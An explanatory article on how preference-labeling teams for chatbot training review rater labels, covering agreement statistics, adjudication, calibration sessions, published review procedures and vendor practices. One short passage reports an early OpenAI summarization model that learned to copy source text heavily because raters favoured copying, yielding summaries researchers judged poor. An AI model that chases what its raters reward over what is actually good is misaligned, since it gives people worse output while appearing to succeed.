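# Reviewer tiers, adjudication and calibration sessions in preference labeling teams

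## What preference raters do and why their work is reviewed

Preference labeling means reading two or more AI responses to the same prompt and recording which is better. Companies that build chatbots pay people to do it, often through contractors, and use the results to train and test new models. The person who makes the first judgment is called a rater. Some projects for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some of those contractors are reviewers, who check other contractors' work, and a team may have several layers of reviewers.

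Checking labels costs money that would otherwise buy more of them. Whether checking is worth the money depends on what goes wrong with the labels.

### One comparison, from prompt to label

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a comparison on which raters split. A user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Response A is a 356-word answer with a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. Response B says in 53 words that it depends on the person's preference. The pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons.

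The rater reads the prompt and both responses, consulting written guidelines. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe how contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read a real user's prompt, summarize what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves much to the rater's judgment. Raters often have little time. In *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025), a rater on Google's products says she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words in 15 minutes, after her employer cut the time for each task from 30 minutes.

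The rater then chooses between responses A and B. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from such choices, gives a typical five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so it rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. This is the preference label, here "B", and it goes to the developer in a batch with many others, often weekly. Lambert points out that the label is only relative, so both responses may be wrong even when one is better.

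A reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, learns from labels like this one. The scores of the two responses imply a probability that a rater would choose B, and training adjusts the model so that the probability of the recorded choice goes up. Developers then train the chatbot itself to write responses that score highly. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, with r for a response's score,

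P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)).

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Training on a wrong label pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a mistake that many raters share pushes the scores the same way each time.

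### Why two raters give different labels

Suppose one rater picks B and a colleague picks A. One of them may have made a careless mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or missing a false statement at the end of a shift. One may have misread the guidelines, for example by applying a rule for medical questions, "explain all the options", to a question about shopping. The prompt may be ambiguous, with no indication of whether the user has no idea where to start or has narrowed the choice to two necklaces and wants help deciding, and those two users would want different answers. Or the raters may understand everything the same way but have different tastes, one for short answers and the other for thorough ones.

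Only the slip and the misreading are plainly errors. In both cases the guidelines determine the right label, and a rater who looked at the passage again would switch to it. When the prompt is ambiguous, each label is right for one thing the user might have meant. When raters differ in taste, the guidelines don't determine which label is right. The developer can add a rule that shorter is better, which would make later votes for the long answer errors. But that rule is a decision about what the chatbot should be like, and it doesn't make earlier labels wrong.

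Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make similar distinctions and match each cause with its own remedy, drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who label data or manage such work. Retraining, feedback or removal may help when annotators (the field's general term for people who label data) do not follow instructions. Vague instructions need rewriting, and items that contain too little information need more or should be removed. The paper also cites research on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which does not fix badly written instructions. Annotator error and unclear instructions can be hard to tell apart, though, since a sentence that half a team misreads is probably badly written.

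Raters disagree often enough for the distinction to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged on about 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, both public datasets, even after excluding cases where everyone had called a tie or had only a slight preference. They attributed most of the divergence to taste and underspecified prompts, and a minor part to rater error.

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. These were ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, and 75 is a small number. Still, some apparent disagreement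 between raters is probably inconsistency within each rater. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels record no preference at all, only an answer made up on the spot because the form required one. Such a label is hard to call an error, but it isn't a matter of taste either. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, makes a related distinction between random and systematic variation, because only the systematic part is a pattern that a model can learn.

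Some raters do not try. One contractor told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Others broke the rules by having chatbots do the work, and lost their jobs. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects watch for signs of this, such as repetitive wording and suspiciously quick work, so developers pay for review partly to police raters.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to put a number on all this is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. It flatters them, since two raters who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts what chance alone would give:

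kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 80 comparisons, with no ties allowed, and each picks A 40 times and B 40 times. They both pick A on 30 comparisons, both pick B on 30, and split on the other 20, so they agree on 60 out of 80, or 75%. If they had chosen independently, they would both have picked A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both picked B in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

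Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label, so kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Two raters who each pick A nine times in ten will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 90% gives them a kappa of only 0.44, lower than the first pair's. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0. This shows that they agreed about the ordinary pairs, but not whether they could spot a bad one. Preference labeling mostly avoids this problem if the software shuffles which response appears as A, because raters then choose A about half the time.

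Ties are a bigger problem. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers and reached 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, one rater had called a tie and another had chosen a side. When two raters both chose a side, their kappa averaged 0.68. A team's agreement score therefore depends partly on whether its form lets raters choose a tie.

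In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) list the usual bands for interpreting agreement scores, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", and call the bands arbitrary. High agreement also doesn't prove that labels are correct, since two raters who misread a rule in the same way will still agree.

### A small team at work

A hypothetical team has eight raters and one reviewer, Marta, who used to be a rater. Every Friday the team delivers a batch of 2,000 labels. Most comparisons go to one rater, and some go to two.

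On Wednesdays Marta audits the raters' work by drawing 100 finished labels at random and judging the same comparisons herself. She does this without seeing the raters' labels, because it is easy to agree with an answer that is already on the screen. This week she thinks six of the 100 labels break the guidelines, an error rate of 6%.

Two raters, Dan and Priya, judged the necklace comparison. Dan chose the short answer and Priya chose the long one. Marta adjudicated the split by reading both answers and recording "B", which replaced the raters' labels in the batch. When she could not decide about a prompt on drug doses, she escalated it to a researcher at the developer. She also gave Priya feedback in a note explaining the necklace ruling, though Priya could fairly reply that she had broken no rule.

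The whole team holds a calibration session every second Monday. All nine people judge the same 20 comparisons separately, then compare results and agree on how the guidelines apply to the ones they judged differently. The session is also meant to catch drift, a change over time in how the team judges the same kind of item. For example, raters may gradually come to favour longer answers without noticing.

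Some teams have no one in Marta's role. At GlobalLogic, the contractor for the Google work that Bansal reported on, different raters receive the same cases and hold "consensus meetings" when their ratings differ. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers.

### How common these practices are

The broadest count, by Klie and colleagues, covers 591 publications that introduced text datasets. People labeled or wrote the data in 298 of them. Adjudication was relevant to about 200, of which 34% reported majority voting, in which the most frequent label wins, and 14% reported that a skilled person settled the labels by hand. In 46% the method was unclear or missing. Of the publications with human annotators, 18% reported training them and 8% reported giving them feedback. The count does not list calibration sessions separately. Validation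 by experts or by the annotators themselves was more common, at 41%, but most of the published error rates were based on too few items to be reliable.

These shares reflect only what researchers reported, and Klie and colleagues assume that training and feedback happened far more often than the publications mention. Harvey and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this, since eight of their ten interviewees checked some of the labels by hand, usually too informally to publish. The survey's data come from leading academic conferences and stop in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. They cover the practices that preference labeling inherited from research on text, but include little about the contractors who do most of it now. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their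 annotators were or how they trained them.

### Four views on where the money should go

People who run or study labeling disagree about whether Marta's hour on the necklace comparison should have gone to something else.

On one view it was well spent, because a chatbot needs a consistent character and senior reviewers are the right people to set one standard for it and teach that standard to everyone else. Marta's ruling stands, and Priya learns from the note.

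Others prefer to buy additional independent labels, called redundant labels. Five raters judge the necklace pair without consulting each other, the majority decides, and Marta's vote counts no more than Dan's.

Others object to settling the comparison at all. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that discarding disagreement as error erases real variety in human values, and calls for releasing every rater's individual label. The necklace pair would then stay in the data as a three-to-two split.

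The last view is that models can do much of the reviewing. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, language models labeled preference pairs with human guidance. Their labels matched a reference set of human labels more often than those from language models working alone. On Marta's team, a model would read all 2,000 labels before Friday and send her the few that looked doubtful.

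## How documented preference labeling teams arrange their review layers

Marta is her team's only reviewer, but on larger projects a label may pass through several groups of reviewers before anyone trains a model on it. Some reviewers work for the firm that hires the raters and others for the developer, and each group needs rules about how many labels to check and what to do with a bad one. Four research projects have described their rules in enough detail to trace a comparison through each stage of review. The evidence below on the big commercial vendors is pieced together from job adverts, leaked documents and workers' accounts.

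### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

The oldest and simplest of the four procedures comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University project to train a chatbot that would be helpful without being harmful. Raters checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked two responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. These rankings can conflict. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, the fuller answer is both more helpful and more dangerous. Early talks with the labeling team suggested that people would struggle to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so the researchers wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the rankings.

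The researchers hired a local labeling firm instead of recruiting through an online marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, because they wanted legal agreements and face-to-face meetings. Of about 200 candidates, the firm kept 70, all of whom had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test.

From then on, each batch a rater finished went automatically to the firm's quality team, which reviewed it against the researchers' standards. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted all of it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. If agreement was lower, officially rejecting the batch required approval from at least two researchers.

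For a batch of 2,000 labels, the size of Marta's, the researchers must read at least 200 under this rule and can tolerate up to 20 disagreements. A later section covers the statistics of how much they can then infer about the other 1,800.

The rule makes rejecting a batch harder than accepting one. Dai and colleagues don't explain why they required a second approval, but a rejection presumably costs the firm money, and a single researcher might be rejecting labels over a matter of taste. They say they stopped at 90% because full agreement was unrealistic and too expensive for the firm, and because insisting on it might have introduced the researchers' own biases into the data. That last reason implies that some disagreements aren't errors, but the rule counts every disagreement as one. A batch with 15 differences of taste in its sample would fail if the sample also contained more than five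 real mistakes.

Separately, the firm's quality team collected anything ambiguous that came up during labeling and raised it with the researchers in frequent, sometimes daily, meetings. The researchers could then fix an instruction before a misreading spread through several batches. The published procedure does not specify how much of each batch the firm's team read, whether the researchers could see the raters' labels while checking, or who redid the work after a rejection. Researchers from the project later released PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset.

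### Two checks of 30% and the power to overturn

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a newer project from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, has more review layers and gives later reviewers power over earlier ones. The team built a test and a training dataset for Chinese-language reward models. They employed 29 full-time raters, all with bachelor's degrees, and had used the review procedure on other preference data for more than six months before applying it to the test.

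Each prompt comes with five responses, and raters compare three at a time. A rater scores and ranks the responses, then checks for contradictions between the ranking and the scores before anyone else sees the work.

1. Two raters judge the same prompt independently, with a target of 90% agreement.
2. Where they differ, they discuss the case and try to reach consensus by applying the guidelines, setting personal judgment aside.
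3. If a significant disagreement survives the discussion, they escalate it to the data delivery team, from there to the data operations team, and finally to the algorithm developers.
4. The data delivery team checks 30% of the labels.
5. The data operations team carries out what the paper calls "another independent 30% verification".
6. The research team validates the final results.

The first three steps deal with visible disagreements, and the last three check for unnoticed errors, including those on which both raters agreed. An algorithm then turns the comparisons into a ranking and treats responses as equally good if their comparisons contradict each other.

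On this team, Dan and Priya would have tried to settle the necklace comparison between themselves before taking it to a reviewer. The section on adjudication discusses whether such discussions produce better labels or just favor the more stubborn rater. The instruction to follow the guidelines at least gives the pair a basis for argument, but it doesn't help much when the guidelines don't cover whether a short answer beats a long one. They would probably escalate that case, and an algorithm developer might have to settle it.

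Wen and colleagues don't specify whether the 90% agreement target applies to one prompt's comparisons, a day's work or a whole batch. The difference matters because two raters could meet the target over a month while disagreeing on most of the medical prompts.

The paper also leaves unclear how much the two 30% checks overlap. If the teams draw their samples independently, reviewers check 51% of labels at least once (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), including 9% that they check twice. If the data operations team avoids labels that its colleagues have checked, coverage rises to 60%. If it draws only from those labels, coverage stays at 30%. The paper also gives no share for the researchers' final validation, so anyone copying the procedure would have to choose both the overlap and that share.

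#### What "single-blind" probably means

Wen and colleagues call the raters' work double-blind, which presumably means that neither rater sees the other's label. They call the later checks single-blind but don't define the term. They say they chose single-blind review because it lets the reviewers, who are more experienced than the raters but far fewer, cover more labels.

This makes most sense if reviewers can see the label they are checking, because reading two responses and confirming a colleague's choice takes less time than judging them from scratch. On that reading, either the rater's identity is hidden from the reviewer or the reviewer's is hidden from the rater. The project's precautions also support this reading, since they are meant to stop reviewers from simply agreeing with a label, which reviewers can do only if they see it. Marta hides the raters' labels from herself to avoid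 this, and can check only 100 labels a week.

As a precaution, the teams regularly mix test items into the reviewers' ordinary work. They agree on the correct answers together and keep adding new items. A test item will catch a reviewer who approves everything only if the label shown with it is wrong, and the paper does not report how many test items have wrong labels.

The other precaution is that later reviewers can inspect the work of earlier layers and reject labels that have already been approved. Suppose a member of the data delivery team approves a label that favors a response with a false claim about drug doses. If the data operations team samples that label and notices the claim, it overturns the approval, which exposes the first reviewer's mistake. Wen and colleagues argue that this makes reviewers accountable and encourages them to think independently.

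The incentive is probably real but weaker than it sounds. If the two samples are independent, a careless approval has a 70% chance of never reaching the data operations team. A reviewer who dislikes being overruled could also learn to guess what that team prefers, which would produce few reversals without much independent thought. A published count of reversals would help a little, but a low count could mean either that the first check worked or that the second was not done carefully.

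The same two teams handle both escalations and audits. The data delivery team settles cases that raters escalate and also audits finished labels, so it may end up checking its own rulings. This is one good reason to let a later review layer overturn an earlier one.

### Checking the reasons when no choice can be wrong

Both of these projects assume that a reviewer can tell a good label from a bad one. Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset, deliberately drops this assumption. Its 3,603 participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Under those instructions, Dan and Priya are both right about the necklaces, so no reviewer has grounds to overrule either.

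A reviewer can still check whether a rater read the responses. Every rater began with ten practice tasks, each a conversation of several turns. Just over 9% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests. In one example, the prompt is a request for an essay for a school science project. One response is an essay, and the others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Raters who failed two or more of these tests had to leave.

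Raters also had to explain their choices in writing and in detail. The project trained its own auditors and the vendor's managers to grade these explanations as high, medium or low quality, and they audited a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations.

The project applied its standards to groups as well as to individuals. It divided raters into queues of 500 people who shared a country and language. A queue could begin the main phase only after its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests and earned a medium or high grade on at least 85% of their audited explanations.

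During the main phase, raters wrote explanations for 28% of their labels, and auditors graded samples of these explanations in the same way. The project removed people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, pasted the same text into different tasks, or appeared to have used an AI tool to write their explanations. It usually responded to weak work with more guidance, but over the whole project it removed more than 350 raters who had failed several checks.

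This kind of review screens raters without changing their choices, which suits a project that wants to record differences in taste. It should catch people who aren't reading, but it is less likely to catch a fluent writer who picks at random and makes up a sensible reason. It may also be unfair to a thoughtful rater who writes badly.

The vendor's staff audited every country's work, so raters had to write their explanations in English, even when judging responses in Hindi or Italian. The dataset's makers think this may have made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries. That may have narrowed the range of opinion the dataset was meant to capture.

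### Comparing raters with an expert in each language

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) at Meta collected judgments of how native-sounding chatbots' responses were in 47 language varieties, including romanized Urdu and two kinds of Portuguese. A central quality team couldn't check a judgment about, for example, humor in Gujarati, so the researchers built their review around a second group of people who spoke the languages.

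An outside vendor supplied three raters for each language. The researchers also hired their own experts, one for each of 43 languages, after a 30-minute interview with a specialist. Raters scored each of two responses from 1 to 5, so the preference label came from comparing the scores, and ties were possible. The experts scored a subset of the same responses, and the researchers treated those scores as the correct, or "gold", labels.

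Before starting, the vendor's raters took quizzes on the guidelines and then the same practice tests as the experts. The researchers had scored the test examples in advance, and the pass mark was 80%. People who failed received more training, whereas Dai and colleagues' firm turned most of its candidates away. The tests for experts used English examples, so passing one showed that a person understood the guidelines but not that they could apply them in another language such as Thai.

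Once work began, the experts could raise questions in two or three live sessions a week, and the vendor's raters in one. Harder questions went into an escalation log, a shared record of unclear cases and clarifications. An entry in the log can lead to a clearer guideline for every later comparison, but it need not change the label that prompted it. In CHEEMS, by contrast, escalation moves a specific comparison up until someone settles it. The experts also filled in a survey after each task, noting anything particular to their language and any patterns in the responses.

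Unlike a calibration session, a question session covers only points people know they are unsure about. If all three raters in a language confidently misread a rule, nobody will ask about it.

To find such cases, the researchers compared the raters' scores with the experts', looking for severe errors and consistent misreadings, and used quality reports on the vendor to follow up what they found. This method depends on the expert being right. When Whitehouse and colleagues later tested AI models against the data, they used the expert's score wherever they had one and averaged the raters' scores elsewhere. One expert could therefore outweigh three raters, and in a language with only one expert, no other expert could dispute the score.

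The project reports better agreement than in its pilot, where even the researchers struggled to agree about locally appropriate tone in languages they spoke. In the five pilot languages, the share of paired ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84%, though in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. The team had also changed the prompts, guidelines and labeling software by then, as well as how it organized its raters, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from the sessions or the expert checks.

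### Reviewer tiers at the large vendors

The researchers behind these four projects had a reason to document their methods, because other researchers would want to judge the data. Commercial vendors have less reason to do so. Information about their review tiers comes partly from the vendors and partly from people who worked for them, and the two kinds of evidence need to be kept separate.

#### What the companies state

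Scale AI recruits many of its raters through a platform called Outlier. A 2024 job advert on the University of Miami's careers site listed "reviewing the work of fellow writers" among the Outlier role's tasks, alongside assessing AI-generated text and writing original responses. By the company's own description, reviewing could therefore be part of an ordinary contributor's job.

Google and GlobalLogic, the contractor whose raters hold consensus meetings, have mostly discussed who is responsible for working conditions on the Google work. Google told reporters that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are responsible because they are the employers, according to HR Grapevine (2025), and GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google is right, the contractor decides raters' hours and treatment, even though Google receives the labels.

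#### What workers and leaked documents report

Workers' accounts match the Outlier advert in showing that the same people label and review. One contractor's profile on OpenTrain AI, a hiring site, gives the job title "Senior Reviewer & Attempter" and lists both labeling and checking other people's submissions. The word "senior" suggests more than one level of seniority, but a self-written profile is weak evidence of how people are promoted.

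In *Obnoxious*, an anonymous Glassdoor review, an Outlier evaluator complains that reviewers were "often unqualified taskers themselves" and describes having to pester team leaders and queue managers for work, even after completing more than 60 training sessions. This is one annoyed person's account, and having been a rater doesn't disqualify a reviewer, since Marta had been one too. But the complaint suggests that whoever controls the queue can leave a rater without work. The research papers hardly mention this power, which is separate from a reviewer's power to reject labels.

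Spam flooded a Scale AI program called "Bulba Experts" between March 2023 and April 2024, according to Futurism, which drew on leaked internal files that the magazine *Inc* obtained. The program was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI, but contributors sent in gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text, and in many cases they still got paid. It is unclear from this account whether reviewers missed the spam or found it too late to withhold payment.

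Another leak concerns Surge AI, which hires contractors through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation.Tech. According to Futurism, the leaked guidelines date from July 2024 and cover subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. They deal with what raters should accept in a response, not with who checks the raters.

GlobalLogic's rater titles separate two kinds of work, and a "super rater" isn't necessarily anyone's reviewer. The company had long used "generalist raters" for Google's search results, and in 2023 it added "super raters" for Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The super raters do have some hierarchy among themselves. Fortune (2025) describes Ricardo Levario, who brought a labor complaint, as a task lead on a team of super raters.

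Workers' accounts of time limits vary. The rater in the previous section had 15 minutes for each task, and another told Bansal they had dozens of tasks a day, each due within ten minutes. A Particle News summary of *Wired*'s reporting mentions timers of about five minutes, though a summary is weaker evidence than the article. A journalist who took on rating work at Outlier told Nieman Lab that most of it came in 30-minute blocks. The differences may reflect different projects. All these limits apply to people making first judgments, so they don't show how long a reviewer gets, but a rater with five minutes will probably leave more errors for a reviewer to find.

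The vendor accounts are too patchy to set beside the published procedures, which compare as follows.

| Project | Who reviews | Share checked | What is hidden | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | The vendor's quality team, then researchers | Vendor's share unclear; researchers sample at least 10% of each batch | Unclear | Below 90% agreement, two researchers can reject the batch |
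| CHEEMS (Wen and colleagues) | Data delivery team, data operations team, then researchers | 30%, then another 30%; researchers' share unclear | Probably each rater's label from the other; "single-blind" review has no definition | Raters discuss and escalate splits; later layers can overturn approvals |
| Community Alignment | Project auditors and the vendor's managers | A sample of written explanations, which accompany 28% of labels in the main phase | Which tasks are attention tests | More guidance or removal; a queue below 85% stays in training |
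| MENLO (Whitehouse and colleagues) | Language experts and researchers | A subset of unclear size | Unclear | Retraining below 80% on the tests; follow-up on consistent errors |

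## The case for one standard set by senior reviewers

When Marta replaced Dan's and Priya's labels on the necklace comparison with her own, she treated the question as having one right answer. The best defense of this is that a company training a chatbot has usually decided how the chatbot should behave, including when it should refuse and how much it should hedge, and hires raters to apply those decisions to thousands of cases. The company has no particular interest in which answers the raters themselves prefer. On this view, a label is right if it applies the policy correctly, and the people who wrote the policy are the best judges of that.

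The right label can depend heavily on the developer's policy. When OpenAI was developing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A full answer to a dangerous request could therefore win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in evaluation, and both labels would be correct. Asking the raters what they personally preferred would not have revealed which order OpenAI wanted.

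### The prescriptive approach

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), a paper on tasks such as spotting hate speech, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call this way of working prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one belief written down in guidelines. They call annotation descriptive when each person gives their own view. They don't rank the two, but they want dataset makers to choose one, because data collected without a choice neither records the range of opinion nor applies any rule consistently. One of their examples is a social media company, which has to enforce its content policy whatever its moderators think of it. A developer with a policy for its chatbot is in much the same position.

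In practice, a single standard makes disagreement between raters useful. Röttger and colleagues call such disagreement "a call to action", because under a prescriptive approach it means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Marta can retrain the rater in the first case and rewrite the guideline in the second.

Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people judge the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 73.9% of the time, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.20. (Chance agreement was about 67% because one label dominated.) The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. They agreed 72.5% of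 the time, with a kappa of 0.15.

So spelling out the standard had a large effect, while just telling people that one existed had no measurable effect. Guidance such as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", from the leaked OpenAI guide, looks more like the short definition. Still, deciding whether a tweet is hateful is simpler than comparing two long answers.

In the Safe RLHF project, Dai and colleagues found a smaller effect in preference labeling itself. Raters ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also gave a single overall preference. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of the harmlessness rankings, but on 61.7% of the overall preferences. When the researchers checked the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate rankings and less than 80% of the overall preferences. Asking a more definite question raised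 agreement between raters by five to seven points, rather than twenty.

### How OpenAI managed its early raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. They defined the goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters to stand in for them because, they explain, they had limited capacity to do the comparisons themselves.

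They were so explicit because of an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Researchers taught the task to a few trusted raters at Scale AI, and Scale used items that several of them agreed on as benchmarks. The resulting model wrote summaries that raters liked but researchers thought were fairly poor. Raters had favored summaries that copied from the original text, and the model copied heavily.

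Stiennon and colleagues kept much closer contact with their raters. They did many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters, and then wrote instructions that included answers to those raters' questions. New raters went through paid training. For some training comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the work, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and researchers sometimes held video calls with individual raters to go over disagreements.

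On a subset of comparisons, excluding ties, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error two points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error four points). Raters therefore appear to have matched a researcher about as often as another researcher did. That is a good result if the aim is to find people who can stand in for researchers, but it also raises doubts about using researchers as the standard, since they disagreed among themselves on about a quarter of the comparisons. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) makes this point and suggests that researchers need some improvement before they can serve as a good baseline.

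The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This is probably the paper's best evidence for a single standard, because it suggests that senior people can arrive at one even if they don't start with one. It is better support for rulings that reviewers have discussed than for Marta's first reaction. The section on adjudication covers whether discussion led to better answers or only to matching ones.

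However, leaving out the labels of workers with lower agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate. If those workers had mostly been making mistakes, removing their labels should have helped, although it also left fewer labels to train on.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates before hiring about 40 contractors. They compared candidates' labels with their own on flagging sensitive content and ranking responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. They also scored candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, looking for about six out of seven. They kept the team small so they could easily talk to its members, and they amended any instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent.

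The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired from the same vendors without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening was designed largely to find people who were good with sensitive material, so the lower agreement doesn't mean it failed. But choosing raters whose judgments match the researchers' evidently doesn't guarantee that the raters will agree with each other.

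### How a ruling becomes a precedent

When Marta rules on one necklace comparison, she fixes one label out of 2,000. Her ruling is more useful if she records her reason and turns it into a rule. Suppose she writes that the user gave no budget, occasion or details about the recipient, so most of the long answer was guesswork. She then adds this to the guidelines: "If a user asks which of two everyday purchases is better and gives no details, prefer the shorter answer, provided it names something the choice depends on."

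The following week, raters meet these comparisons:

| User's question | Responses | Result under the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Leather or canvas bag? | A long list of factors; a short answer that mentions weight and rain | The short answer wins |
| Leather or canvas bag? | A long list of factors; the single word "leather" | No preference for the short answer, which names nothing the choice depends on |
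| Gold or silver necklace for a sister with a nickel allergy? | One long answer and one short | The sentence doesn't apply, because the user gave details; raters judge which answer handles the allergy better |
| Ibuprofen or paracetamol? | One long answer and one short | The sentence doesn't apply; the medical rule, "explain all the options", does |
| Rent or buy a house? | One long answer and one short | Unclear, since a house is hardly an everyday purchase; the raters ask Marta |

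The house question will produce another ruling and perhaps another sentence. InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines contain a rule of the same kind. Raters should normally prefer the more truthful and harmless response, but they should choose the more helpful one if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

New rules can also conflict with older labels. Labels from the week before Marta's ruling may favor long answers, and a reward model trained on both weeks would learn from contradictory examples. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guidelines were behind each label, information that annotation projects normally lose. With that record, Marta could find every label that depended on a guideline sentence she later changed.

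In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past decisions guide people better than written rules. Their 95 participants, drawn from three Reddit communities and two groups of crowd workers, either decided whether a comment should stay up or rated how toxic a post was. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and those cases determined the decision. In four of the five groups, past cases led to the answer recorded as correct 16 to 23 percentage points more often than guidelines did.

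The precedents had to be binding, though. Participants in those four groups who read the same cases but were free to decide for themselves did no better than people with guidelines. The fifth group showed the reverse pattern. For Marta, this suggests that a folder of past rulings will do little if raters treat it as background reading. The experiment took its precedents and correct answers from the same datasets, so it shows that precedents help people reproduce a group's judgments, but not that those judgments were wise. It also didn't have participants compare chatbot responses.

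### Whose taste goes into the standard

A critic can reply that "applying the policy" really means following Marta's taste, since no guideline covered the necklace question until she made one up. Ouyang and colleagues concede something similar about their own project. They write that "we are aligning to our preferences", because they wrote the instructions and answered the questions about edge cases.

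Even a long policy needs a lot of interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time OpenAI's full published specification and had them judge whether responses complied with it. Any two models agreed about 70% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The researchers designed the test prompts to set values against each other, so ordinary prompts would probably cause less disagreement. They also found very different responses that all complied, which is a particular problem for preference labeling because a policy that permits two responses doesn't determine which is better.

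Writing more rules only partly helps. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, point out that adding principles leaves fewer comparisons that the guidelines don't cover but tends to create more on which the principles conflict. Narrower principles tend to conflict less but leave more comparisons uncovered. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every preference label involves interpretation, since a principle like "avoid harm" doesn't specify in advance what to give up to avoid it.

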